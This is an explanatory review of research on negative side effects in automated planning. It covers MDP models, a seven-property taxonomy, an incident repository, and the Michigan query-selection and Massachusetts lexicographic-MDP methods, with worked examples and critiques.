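# Negative side effects research in automated planning and multi-agent systems

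## What is a negative side effect, and how does an incomplete model cause one?

In automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects. An agent is any robot or program that chooses what to do. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) introduces the problem with a common example, in which a robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. The shortest route crosses a rug. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects speed but not what a box does to a rug, so the robot takes the shortest route, delivers the box on time and leaves the rug dirty. The robot has not malfunctioned, and it has performed well by the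 only standard its designers gave it.

Since about 2017, a few university groups have worked on such agents. Some members come from planning and others from multi-agent systems, the study of several decision-makers acting in one environment. They have built methods for asking people which changes they permit, learning from people's objections, rearranging the room, and keeping an agent out of the way of others. All of this work starts from a mathematical description of the agent's task, and negative side effects arise from what that description omits.

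### The box and the rug as a Markov decision process

The description is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the situations the agent can be in, and its actions are the things the agent can do there. A transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s; for the box, that number is a small penalty for every moment. A full specification also includes a starting state and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

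In a factored MDP, each state is a list of values for separate features, such as the position of the box, whether a door is open, and whether a rug is clean. Every yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so thirty of them give more than a billion. Designers therefore have a reason to leave out features that don't affect the task, such as whether a rug is clean when the task is to move a box quickly.

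A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect by following it from the start. Planning means finding the policy with the highest value. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, the route over the rug takes 8 moves, the route around it takes 12, and there is no discounting. The two policies then have values of −8 and −12, so the planner picks the route over the rug. With a penalty of 10 for dirtying the rug, the values become −18 and −12, and the detour is better. With a penalty of 3, they are −11 and −12, and the robot should still cross the rug. The right behaviour depends on how much the owner minds the dirt, and the model lacks that information. Saisubramanian and her co-authors note that someone who would have to wait ten times longer for the box may prefer some dirt on the rug.

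Their formal definition separates whether a side effect occurs from how much anyone minds it. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ, a sequence of states and actions, in environment E. The definition assumes that this function exists, but not that the agent has it. A separate penalty function depends on the trajectory, the environment and a parameter θ for the user's tolerance, so the same track across the same rug can carry a large penalty in one household and none in another. A side effect is "Markovian" if the harm appears immediately after a single action. The methods in the 2022 paper deal only with Markovian side effects, so they don't cover harm that builds up over many actions, such as a rug wearing through after 500 crossings.

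### Different gaps in a model

Designers cannot close every gap in a model in advance. They would have to list every condition on which an action's success depends (the qualification problem) and every consequence of the action (the ramification problem), both long-standing difficulties in artificial intelligence. People also use products in untested settings and differ in which side effects bother them. A model can omit a detail, such as a rug, in more than one way, and each method in this literature addresses one kind of gap and assumes the rest of the model is correct.

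The robot may be unable to represent the harm. If its state consists only of its own position and the box's, a room with a clean rug and a room with a dirty one are the same state. The robot could learn from the owner's complaints only which squares of this floor to avoid, which would no longer help once somebody moved the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, address this weakness of learning from feedback by having a person make small changes to the surroundings, such as rolling up the rug, so that the robot's usual policy does less damage. According to the 2022 paper, learning needs a state description rich enough to capture the side effect, while environment shaping works with any state description but needs surroundings that the user can change.

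The model is incomplete in a different way when the robot's state records the rug but the reward doesn't penalize dirtying it. The robot can learn the missing penalty from feedback. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly assume that side effects correlate with features the agent already has. In their test, an agent crosses a grid with puddles, and its state records whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby. A penalty learned for "fast, puddle, pedestrian" therefore carries over to a new map. They also assume that the best policy for the task in the agent's model is the best for that task in the real environment, so the model must be right about boxes and routes even if it is incomplete about rugs and puddles.

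Work at Toronto on symbolic planning, in which goals and actions are logical statements, similarly began by assuming that the planner has an accurate model of what actions do but an incomplete goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* drops the assumption that the model is accurate. It defines a side effect by what changes in the real world, so a plan can have side effects that the planner's model fails to predict.

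In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh at Michigan give the agent the complete MDP, including the fact that walking on a carpet dirties it. However, the agent doesn't know which changes the user permits. Their simulated robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a carpet, and the alternatives involve moving boxes that might hold something fragile or opening a door that the user might want shut. The agent sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has been told nothing about, and it treats the unknown ones as forbidden until the user says otherwise. It can ask about the unknown features because it has a list of them. The box-pushing robot has no such list, so it cannot ask about the rug.

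Of these starting points, Michigan's requires the most from the designer. A designer who has remembered to include the carpet's cleanliness in the model has already done much of the hard part, and only a yes-or-no question for the user remains.

### The survey's definition and taxonomy

This section's opening definition comes from a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, which circulated as a preprint from 2020 and then appeared in *AI Magazine*. The survey limits the term to agents deployed in the open world, outside the controlled conditions of design and testing, and excludes system failures and deliberate attacks. The 2022 paper adds the word "unmodeled". Read strictly, that word would exclude the Michigan carpet example, because the Michigan agent does predict the dirt. The survey's broader wording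 therefore fits the literature better.

The survey sorts side effects by seven properties. The examples below come from the survey, except those for exclusivity, which come from a collection of incidents its authors started.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car that splashes pedestrians falls in the middle; one that misses a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
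| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Repainting removes marks from a wall; nothing undoes a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot dirties rugs often if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box may scratch the wall in only 20 percent of slips |
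| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A robot vacuum cleaner caught in a sleeper's hair stops cleaning; one that chips paint off doors finishes its round |

Some of these properties describe the agent as much as the harm. A robot can observe a scratch only if it has a camera and a suitable feature in its state. The survey distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as bad, and a robot that detects a scratch may have no information that people dislike scratches. When a person supplies the feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that cause the harm, whereas an agent working alone would need general knowledge about what people value. Whether an effect is avoidable also depends on the actions available to the agent. For example, a car with a slow gear can cross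 a puddle without soaking anyone.

The survey's case for the field rests mainly on the severity of side effects. Trivial effects need no remedy, and safety-critical ones call for withdrawing and redesigning the product, though the authors expect designers to test for catastrophic failures before release. They conjecture that many side effects lie between these extremes, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to end a service, and that an agent able to adjust after deployment would be useful for these. The conjecture is plausible, but they give no counts to support it. Side effects also differ in exclusivity, meaning whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. The authors observe that those that do are fairly easy to notice, and that most research concerns those that don't.

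### Can side effects occur without misaligned values?

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue in the survey that negative side effects are distinct from the value alignment problem, in which an agent behaves unsafely because its objective does not match human values. Misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects, they write, but a side effect does not show that a system is misaligned. Their main example is from Boston, where seagulls standing in the road stopped self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles. The objective was sound, because users want cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars did not know that edging forward startles the birds. Engineers later added that knowledge.

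Press reports give different accounts of the problem. The cars belonged to nuTonomy, which was testing in Boston by early 2017. Quartz's *Seagulls*, the article that the survey cites, repeats a Bloomberg report that the gulls ignored the company's quiet electric cars and that engineers programmed the cars to creep forward. An earlier Boston Globe account, quoted in Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*, describes a fault in recognition. According to nuTonomy's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, a single bird was often small enough for the software to ignore, but a flock looked like one big object, so the company had to train the car to recognise birds. According to this account and The Drive's *NuTonomy's Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*, the cars already rolled slowly towards the gulls until the birds flew off. nuTonomy (2017)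 told the city of Boston that its cars had repeatedly met gulls and that "we now identify them correctly". The company may have programmed the cars to creep forward and trained them to recognise birds at different times, but the survey mentions only the creeping forward.

On either account, the gulls are a poor example of a side effect. The car got stuck, so it failed at its own task of reaching a destination. Nothing outside that task suffered, unless one counts the drivers waiting behind. The taxonomy includes side effects that prevent completion of the task, but if a stalled car qualifies, so does nearly every planning failure, and the survey's exclusion of system failures would have little effect. The case better illustrates distributional shift, the difference between the conditions in which engineers test a system and those in which people use it. Iagnemma said the company had not encountered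 seagulls during its tests in Singapore.

The claim holds even without its example. If the box-pushing robot's reward penalises dirty rugs as heavily as its owner would, but its transition function omits the mud under the box, the robot has the right objective but still dirties the rug because its prediction is wrong. The survey also argues that some side effects are unavoidable, and that a user who understands this may accept the system as it is. This argument is absent from the version that Saisubramanian and colleagues posted in August 2020. It seems correct, provided the agent has no less harmful option. For example, if all roads have puddles and the trip is important enough, a car that weighed every splash properly would still make the trip.

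Neither argument works for the original box and rug example, where the reward has no term for the rug. By the survey's own description of alignment, an objective that omits something people care about fails to match their values. The same applies to the splashed pedestrians, because the survey attributes the splashing to a car that optimises travel time. So the claim holds when the agent's predictions are incomplete, but it is doubtful when the reward is incomplete. The distinction has some practical use, because better data about the world can correct a bad prediction, but only people can say how much they value a clean rug.

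### A repository of real incidents

At the time of the survey, researchers tested their methods mainly in toy domains such as gridworlds, which are small simulated maps made of squares. The survey team set up a public repository of incidents involving real products, so that others could check their assumptions against them and find better tests. Anyone could report a case through an online form for the team to review.

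The repository has moved from the University of Massachusetts to Oregon State University, where it is titled *Negative Side Effects*. Three of its seven entries are about Roomba vacuum cleaners. One smeared dog faeces around a house, one caught the hair of a woman asleep on a floor in South Korea, and one chipped paint from the bottoms of doors. In the other four, lane-keeping systems swerved left and right without warning the driver, Amazon's Alexa ordered dollhouses after hearing a phrase on television, Facebook's moderation software mistakenly blocked small businesses' advertisements, and gulls in Boston held up cars.

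Oregon State University still had the reporting page online in early 2026, and it still invited people to submit cases. But the newest incident dates from November 2020, and there is no sign that the collection has grown since its first months. The only contributors are two of the survey's authors, Saisubramanian with six entries and Kamar with one.

The entries need some care as evidence. The one on seagulls dates the incident to September 2018, but that is when the Quartz article appeared, more than a year after nuTonomy reported the problem. It also includes a detail missing from the Quartz article, that the driver took control to startle the birds. Only four of the seven entries describe a system that otherwise did its job, which is the 2022 paper's condition for the side effects it studies. The Roomba that mistook hair for dust and the software that mistook advertisements for forbidden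 content look more like classification errors. The list also did not displace the toy domains, at least at first, since the 2022 paper still tested environment shaping on what it calls "proof-of-concept domains".

### The research groups from 2017

The Michigan and Massachusetts researchers both started from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016), which named avoiding negative side effects as one of several practical research problems. The paper inspired the Michigan group's simulated rooms, and the Massachusetts group took the term "negative side effects" from it.

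Research on asking users about side effects began at Michigan with a 2017 talk by Singh, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, at a workshop on aligned artificial intelligence at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The paper, with Shun Zhang and Edmund Durfee, followed in 2018. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied an agent that starts without a safe policy and must find one with as few questions as possible, or prove that none exists.

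The phrase first had a narrower meaning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A planner that considers every possible outcome of every action can take very long, so planners often use a reduced model that keeps only some outcomes, such as the most likely ones. If an omitted outcome occurs, the agent reaches a state for which it has no action and has to stop and plan again. In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) call this a negative side effect when it happens somewhere dangerous. Their example is a robot on a pavement that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the planner ignores sliding, the robot may have to stop in traffic to plan a new route.

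Formally, a state belongs to the side effects of a reduced model if some action can lead to it, the reduced model omits it from that action's outcomes, and a person has marked it as unsafe for replanning. A planner can reduce these side effects by mixing two levels of detail. It estimates from thirty small sample problems how likely the agent is to reach a dangerous state. It then considers every outcome where the estimate is 0.25 or more, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested this on electric-vehicle charging, using data from a university campus, and on two standard planning problems, a racetrack and a sailing task. They report far fewer side effects with no loss of speed.

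The 2019 model is deliberately incomplete. A complete model exists, and using it would remove every side effect of this sort, but the planner ignores part of it to save time. After Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research joined the two authors, the group dropped that premise and studied agents for which nobody has a complete model. The four properties in the earlier paper's table (reversibility, severity, avoidability and observability) all reappear among the survey's seven.

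After a short paper in May 2020, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) described more fully an agent that learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then plans with its task as a higher priority than avoiding them. Saisubramanian and colleagues posted the first version of the survey on 24 August. Work on environment shaping followed in 2021, and by the end of that year Saisubramanian had moved to Oregon State University.

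Toronto researchers joined this work with *Be Considerate* (June 2021), which studies agents that learn by trial and error and cites the Michigan and Massachusetts papers. They extended the work to symbolic planning in 2022. The survey had named harm by several agents acting together as an open question. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses that question, citing the Toronto papers and those of Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein.

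## How does an agent choose what to ask a person before it acts?

Zhang and colleagues, the Michigan group, argue that it would be too tedious for users if, to avoid unwanted side effects, a robot asked about every object it might disturb. In a furnished house the list of questions would be long, and most of the answers would not change the robot's route. In their 2018 paper, the agent already has a safe way to do its task and is looking for a better one. It may interrupt the user once and ask about at most k features. In their 2020 paper, the agent does not yet have a safe way to do its task and may ask several questions, one feature at a time.

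### Planning with unknown features locked

Both papers call a feature "free" if the agent knows it may change that feature, and "locked" if the agent knows it must not. All other features are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user replies. The user knows whether each feature is free or locked, and both papers assume that the agent's knowledge never contradicts the user's.

A policy is safely optimal if it has the highest value among the policies that never visit a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The agent can find such a policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear. The variables are occupancy measures x(s, a), each of which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The program is as follows.

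- Maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.
- For every state s′, require Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), where the first sum is over actions a′ and the second is over all states and actions. The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state.
- Require x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

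The second line means the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. The third line rules out the forbidden states. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent divides each x(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

The rule requires the occupancy of a forbidden state to be exactly zero, so the agent may not take an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of dirtying the carpet. Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that a designer could allow a small amount of occupancy instead. The rule also forbids opening a door and closing it afterwards, because the agent would pass through states in which the door is open.

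### Finding the features worth asking about

In the Michigan group's example room, if the user forbids the quick path over the carpet, the next best paths to the switch all go through door 2. One requires moving box 1, another requires moving box 2, and the slowest goes around the boxes. The room also contains a third box and a third door, but the agent would gain nothing by asking about them because no path worth taking disturbs either, whatever the user permits.

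Zhang and colleagues define a dominating policy as one that would be safely optimal under some combination of permissions. An unknown feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The agent could find the dominating policies by solving the linear program once for every subset of unknown features that the user might lock, but ten unknown features have 1,024 subsets. The DomPolicies algorithm usually solves it far fewer times because it considers only subsets of the features it has already found to be relevant.

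A smaller, invented example shows how it works. Suppose the agent has four routes to the switch.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | None | −10 |
| Over the carpet | Carpet | −4 |
| Past box 1 and through door 2 | Box 1, door 2 | −5 |
| Through door 2 only | Door 2 | −6 |

DomPolicies starts with no features locked. The best policy is the carpet route, so the carpet is relevant. Next it locks the carpet, and the best policy becomes the route worth −5, which makes box 1 and door 2 relevant. The best route is worth −6 when the carpet and box 1 are locked, and only the safe route remains when the carpet and door 2 are locked. The algorithm has found all four dominating policies by solving four linear programs, rather than one for each of the eight subsets of the three relevant features.

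A pruning rule lets the algorithm skip the other four subsets. Once the algorithm has found the best policy with certain features locked, that policy is still the best if it also locks features the policy doesn't change. For example, the carpet route is best when nothing is locked, so it is also best when the box, the door or both are locked. In the Michigan room, which has four relevant features, the rule removes 11 of the 16 subsets.

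Zhang and colleagues prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy, meaning every policy that is best when some set L of features is locked. For any such L, the algorithm finds the best policy with only some of L locked, namely the features that are on its final list of relevant features. That policy changes no unlisted features, because any feature it changed would be on the list. It therefore respects all of L, and since it was the best policy with no more features locked than L contains, it is also the best policy under L.

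### The question with the smallest maximum regret

The agent now has to choose which relevant features to ask about. In the invented example, suppose it may ask about only one. The benefit of a question depends on which changes the user would permit, and the agent doesn't know this. Zhang and colleagues write u(q, C) for the value of the agent's best safe policy after it asks question q, if C is the set of features the user would let it change. The agent may then change only the features that are in both q and C. The regret of asking q instead of q′ is u(q′, C) − u(q, C). The maximum regret of q is the largest such difference over all possible q′ and C, and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

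If the agent asks about the carpet and the user agrees, it can take a route worth −4, the best available. In the worst case, the user refuses the carpet but would have allowed door 2. The agent must then take the safe route, worth −10, when asking about door 2 would have allowed a route worth −6, so the maximum regret is 4. The route worth −5 does not affect the maximum regret because it needs two permissions, and asking about one feature could not have obtained both.

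If the agent asks about the door, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the carpet. The agent then gets −10 instead of −4, so the maximum regret is 6. Asking about the box also has a maximum regret of 6, and even a "yes" would not help, because the route past the box also requires opening the door. The agent therefore asks about the carpet.

The ranking can be less obvious when the agent may ask about two features at once. Asking about the carpet and the door has a maximum regret of 1, the difference between the routes worth −6 and −5. The maximum regret is 5 for asking about the carpet and the box, and 6 for the door and the box.

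This approach comes from earlier research on agents that are uncertain about what their users value. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) used minimax regret to choose questions about a reward function, and the Michigan group adapted the idea to permissions. The agent doesn't need to estimate how likely each answer is, so the method suits a robot in an unfamiliar house.

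That can be a disadvantage if the agent knows something about its user. Suppose, in the one-question example, that nine in ten users refuse to let the robot walk on the carpet and nine in ten allow it to open the door. An agent using minimax regret would still ask about the carpet, even though that would improve the route's value by only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average, while asking about the door would improve it by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

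### How the two theorems shrink the search

Comparing every question with every other, under every possible set of permissions, is too slow for all but small problems. Zhang and colleagues first show that the agent only needs to compare each question with the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features. For each of these policies, the worst case is that the user would permit changes to exactly the features it changes. The policy that produces the largest regret is the "adversarial policy" for that question. In the example, the adversarial policy for the carpet question is the route through door 2.

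Their theorem on sufficient features lets the agent ignore some relevant features. The agent starts with one question and adds to a pool the features that the question's adversarial policy changes. It then does the same for the other questions it can make from the pool. Once no question brings in a new feature, the best question from the pool is also the best overall. In the example, the carpet question brings in the door, and the door question brings in only the carpet, which is already in the pool, so the agent can stop without considering the box.

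A second theorem, on query dominance, lets the agent reject a question without calculating its maximum regret. Suppose the agent had started with the box question and found a maximum regret of 6, because the question doesn't cover the carpet. The door question doesn't cover the carpet either, so its maximum regret must be at least 6, and the agent can skip it. In general, a new question can be better than an old one only if it covers a feature of the old question's adversarial policy that the old question missed.

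The MMRQ-k algorithm combines these theorems and always finds a question with the smallest maximum regret. The time it saves depends on the layout. The 2018 paper describes one arrangement of n carpets in which an agent asking about two of them has to consider only three, however large n is. In another arrangement, the agent has to evaluate every pair.

### How well the chosen questions performed

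Zhang and colleagues placed ten clean carpets at random on a 6×6 grid for their main experiment and ran 1,500 trials. The robot started in the bottom-left corner and had to turn off a switch in the top-right corner, moving one square north, east or north-east at a time. Crossing a bare square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, and crossing a carpet carried none, so the robot generally preferred carpets. It did not know whether it was allowed to dirty any of them. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe route.

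The researchers compared MMRQ-k with a brute-force search through all questions about relevant features and with a greedy heuristic called Chain of Adversaries. They also tested random questions about relevant features, random questions about any unknown features, and asking nothing. They scored each method by its maximum regret, rescaled so that the best possible question scored 0 and a useless one 1.

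MMRQ-k matched brute force in every case and took less time, and the time difference grew with k. The greedy heuristic often found the best question when k was small but did worse as k increased. When k approached the number of unknown features, all the methods that asked questions did well because there were few possible questions to choose from. MMRQ-k's advantage over the others was largest with ten relevant features and k = 4, which allows 210 possible questions.

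The greedy heuristic builds its question around the policies that offer the largest immediate gains. It can therefore use up its allowance of features on one attractive route without covering a good alternative. In an example from the slides by Zhang and colleagues, the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question. But the heuristic is faster, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) acknowledge in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a short version of the work.

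The scores partly reflect the choice of measure. MMRQ-k provably minimises maximum regret, so it was bound to score 0, and the experiment mainly shows how far the alternatives fall short and how long each method takes. Average regret allows a fairer comparison, because MMRQ-k was not designed to minimise it. Zhang and colleagues report that when the user permits each feature with probability p, MMRQ-k still had lower average regret than the greedy heuristic unless p was close to 0 or 1.

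### Finding a safe policy when none is known

MMRQ-k needs an initial safe policy because it measures regret from the value of that policy. The 2020 paper removes this assumption. It also requires the robot to reach its goal, since otherwise the robot could satisfy every safety constraint by standing still. The robot knows the probability that the user will permit each unknown feature and tries to minimise the expected number of questions. It stops when it finds a safe policy or shows that none exists. If it finds one and may ask more questions, it can switch to the 2018 method to improve that policy.

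One example in the paper has two routes that share a feature. Suppose both routes cross a rug, after which one moves a box and the other opens a door. The user permits the rug with probability 0.5, and the box and the door with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the rug first takes fewer questions on average because a refusal immediately rules out both routes. The average is 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 for the natural strategy of picking the route most likely to be safe and asking first about its most likely permission (here, the box or the door).

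Zhang and colleagues find such questions by keeping two lists. The first contains the features each route needs, here {rug, box} and {rug, door}. If the user has refused at least one feature in every set on this list, no safe policy exists. The second contains the smallest sets of features whose refusal would block every route, here {rug} and {box, door}. If the user has permitted at least one feature in every set on this list, a safe policy exists. The sets on the second list are irreducible infeasible sets, a linear programming term for a group of constraints that together make a problem unsolvable, but would not if any one were removed.

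Each list poses a set cover problem, in which the aim is to choose as few items as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. The robot can choose only which features to ask about, whereas the solver of an ordinary set cover problem chooses the items directly. If the user refuses, the feature helps to cover the first list, and if the user gives permission, it helps to cover the second.

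The simpler of the paper's two heuristics scores each feature by how much asking about it is expected to shrink both lists. The score is the probability of permission times the share of remaining blocking sets that contain the feature, plus the probability of refusal times the share of remaining routes that need it. The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The box and the door each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the rug.

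This heuristic can ask more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the user permits the rug with probability 0.9 but the box and the door with probability only 0.1 each, the robot still starts with the rug and asks 2.71 questions on average. The second heuristic, the inverse coverage ratio, estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, accounting for the probability that a safe policy exists. It starts with the box and then asks about the door, since the user is likely to refuse both, which would show that no safe policy exists. The robot then asks 2.09 questions on average.

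These heuristics have only partial mathematical support. Zhang and colleagues prove that progress on each list is adaptive submodular, which means that the expected benefit of asking about a feature never increases as more answers come in. Golovin and Krause had already shown that choosing the question with the largest immediate benefit is close to optimal for problems of this kind. However, to use this result, the robot would have to know in advance which of the two lists it could cover, and it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues leave a performance guarantee for the combined problem to future work.

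The paper's formula for computing the second list is also narrower than its definition of an irreducible infeasible set, because it accepts only sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes need carpets A and B, B and C, and A and C. Refusing A and B blocks all three routes, and permitting either one reopens a route, so the set of A and B meets the definition. The formula excludes this set because it shares two features with the first route, and it excludes every other set too. A robot using the formula would have an empty second list and would conclude, before asking anything, that a safe policy existed. It would discover the error when the linear program had no solution, so the flaw would not lead it to dirty a carpet.

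The experiments again used carpets on a 6×6 grid, this time with five randomly placed walls. In 200 trials each with 10, 12 and 14 carpets, the agent asked close to the fewest possible questions on average with either heuristic. Finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, and the heuristics were much faster. The inverse coverage ratio came slightly closer to the optimum than the simpler heuristic but took slightly longer.

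The researchers then varied how likely the user was to give permission. Heuristics that pursued only one outcome did well when that outcome was likely, but the two that pursued both stayed close to the optimum throughout. On a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, computing the full lists could take too long, so the robot spent at most five seconds on them and used whatever it had found. It decided when to stop asking by using the linear program rather than the lists, which avoids the false conclusion described above. The inverse coverage ratio again came closest to the benchmark, a hypothetical questioner that already knew all the answers and asked only as many questions as it needed to confirm the outcome.

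### What the agent and the user must already know

The safety guarantee in both papers covers only what the agent's model includes. The agent must also describe the world in terms the user understands. This is easy with features that researchers define by hand, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, but harder for a robot whose features come from machine learning.

Both papers assume that permissions are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the next box from a "no" about this one. They also assume that only the agent changes features. If someone else opens door 2 while the robot is working, the door differs from its starting state, and the robot is in a state that is forbidden under its plan.

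The agent also treats every answer as correct and final. If a user says "yes" by mistake, the agent treats the feature as free and never checks it again. Before the Michigan papers, Regan and Boutilier had listed noisy answers as an important direction for their own regret method. Later research on learning penalties from feedback has the same problem. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses both where to ask and what form of answer to request, but it too assumes that the feedback is accurate. The Michigan experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how often people misunderstand such questions or how many questions they will tolerate.

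A yes-or-no answer may also be too crude, since a user might let the robot open a door only if it closes the door afterwards, or move a box only a short distance. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues added "revertible" doors, which the agent may open if it closes them before it finishes. The greedy heuristic then used both its questions to ask whether door 2 was locked and whether it was revertible. MMRQ-k asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step and permission to leave it open is worth little. But each such refinement adds to the number of cases DomPolicies may have to examine.

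### Can the methods handle larger problems?

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves a linear program for every subset of the relevant features, so each additional relevant feature can double the work. The programs can also be large, because they have a variable for every state and action. Ten carpets on a 36-square grid give up to 36 × 1,024 = 36,864 states, before counting the switch.

Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work. The agent could simplify permissions cautiously, for example by closing every door even if the user would let it leave some open. If it knows that the same permission applies to all boxes, it can ask about only one. It could also skip policies that change more unknown features than it is allowed to ask about, or use approximate policies when it searches for a question.

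They argue that these shortcuts do not affect safety, because the search only determines what the agent asks. A poor question may fail to improve the route, but the agent still computes its final policy with every unpermitted feature locked. At worst, an agent without a safe policy would ask about every unknown feature, and it would still find a safe policy if one existed.

This works well for choosing questions, although the user may have to answer more of them. It doesn't make the final policy easier to compute. In a large enough environment, the agent could not solve that linear program exactly either, and the same paper says that approximate planning methods may not guarantee safety. The guarantee therefore holds only when the agent can enforce the constraints exactly during planning.

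A later comparison suggests that the search can become impractical even on small grids. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ran MMRQ-k on five kinds of gridworld, from 3×3 to 12×12 squares, with every feature unknown and two features per question. It solved none of the problems within the 30-minute limit for each. They report that it spent most of that time computing the dominating policies, whose number grows exponentially.

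Their own method asks about states instead of features. It is for users who are mistaken about the robot's surroundings when they write its reward function, such as someone who doesn't know that the robot can use a movable walkway. The robot assumes that the user chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the world as the user imagines it. The user therefore can't object to a state that an optimal policy visits in that imagined world, but may want the robot to avoid any state that no optimal policy visits there. The robot looks for a plan in the real environment that avoids all the states the user may want it to avoid and reaches all the states the user may want it to reach. If there is no such plan, a linear program identifies the states that cause the conflict, and the robot asks about those.

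On the largest grids this took less than five minutes. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 on a small grid of connected rooms to about 14 on an 11×11 grid with a walkway. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Mechergui and Sreedharan give their robot the user's model of the task, which MMRQ-k doesn't require. The comparison also treats every feature as unknown, which is the hardest setting for a method whose computation depends on the number of relevant features. Still, none of the test grids was larger than 12×12, and a household robot would have to handle far more.

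Few researchers seem to have developed the Michigan algorithms further. Shun Zhang's 2020 dissertation is about choosing questions to improve policies and guarantee safety. The later entries in *Research Overview*, a list of Zhang's publications up to 2024, are on other subjects, including code generation with language models, circuit design and reward models. Mechergui and Sreedharan kept the idea of asking before acting but replaced the search through dominating policies.

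Another objection, from a survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, is that the Michigan methods don't suit side effects that are unavoidable but tolerable, because the agent gives up the task if every route to the goal requires something the user has refused. Stopping is right if the only way forward would break an heirloom. But a passenger whose car cannot avoid puddles would probably prefer to arrive with as little splashing as possible, and can't express that preference through a list of locked features.

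## How can an agent put its task first and still limit side effects?

If a car cannot avoid puddles, its passenger needs a planner that continues the trip and splashes as little as possible. Saisubramanian and colleagues, the Massachusetts group, give the agent two objectives and rank the assigned task above avoiding side effects. The agent may do somewhat worse at its task to reduce side effects, but only up to a limit called the slack.

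### Ordered rewards and the per-state test

The underlying model is the lexicographic MDP. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) developed it for a car that can drive itself only on main roads and whose driver wants a short trip with little manual driving. Under a strict lexicographic ordering that ranks time first, the planner would compare the amount of manual driving only between equally fast routes. Wray and colleagues found this too rigid because it rules out a tiny loss on the higher-ranked objective even for a large gain on the lower-ranked one, so they added slack to allow such trades.

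A lexicographic MDP is an ordinary MDP with several reward functions, ranked by priority, instead of one. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply it to side effects by making R₁ the agent's existing task reward and R₂ a penalty for side effects. The agent learns this penalty from people or by exploring. The slack δ is the largest acceptable loss in expected task reward. Planning then has three steps.

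1. The planner solves the problem for R₁ alone. This gives Q₁(s, a), the total task reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does the task as well as possible.
2. In each state, the planner keeps only the actions that pass the test max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where the maximum is over all actions a′. The number η is the loss allowed at a single step.
3. The planner solves the problem again for R₂, using only the remaining actions.

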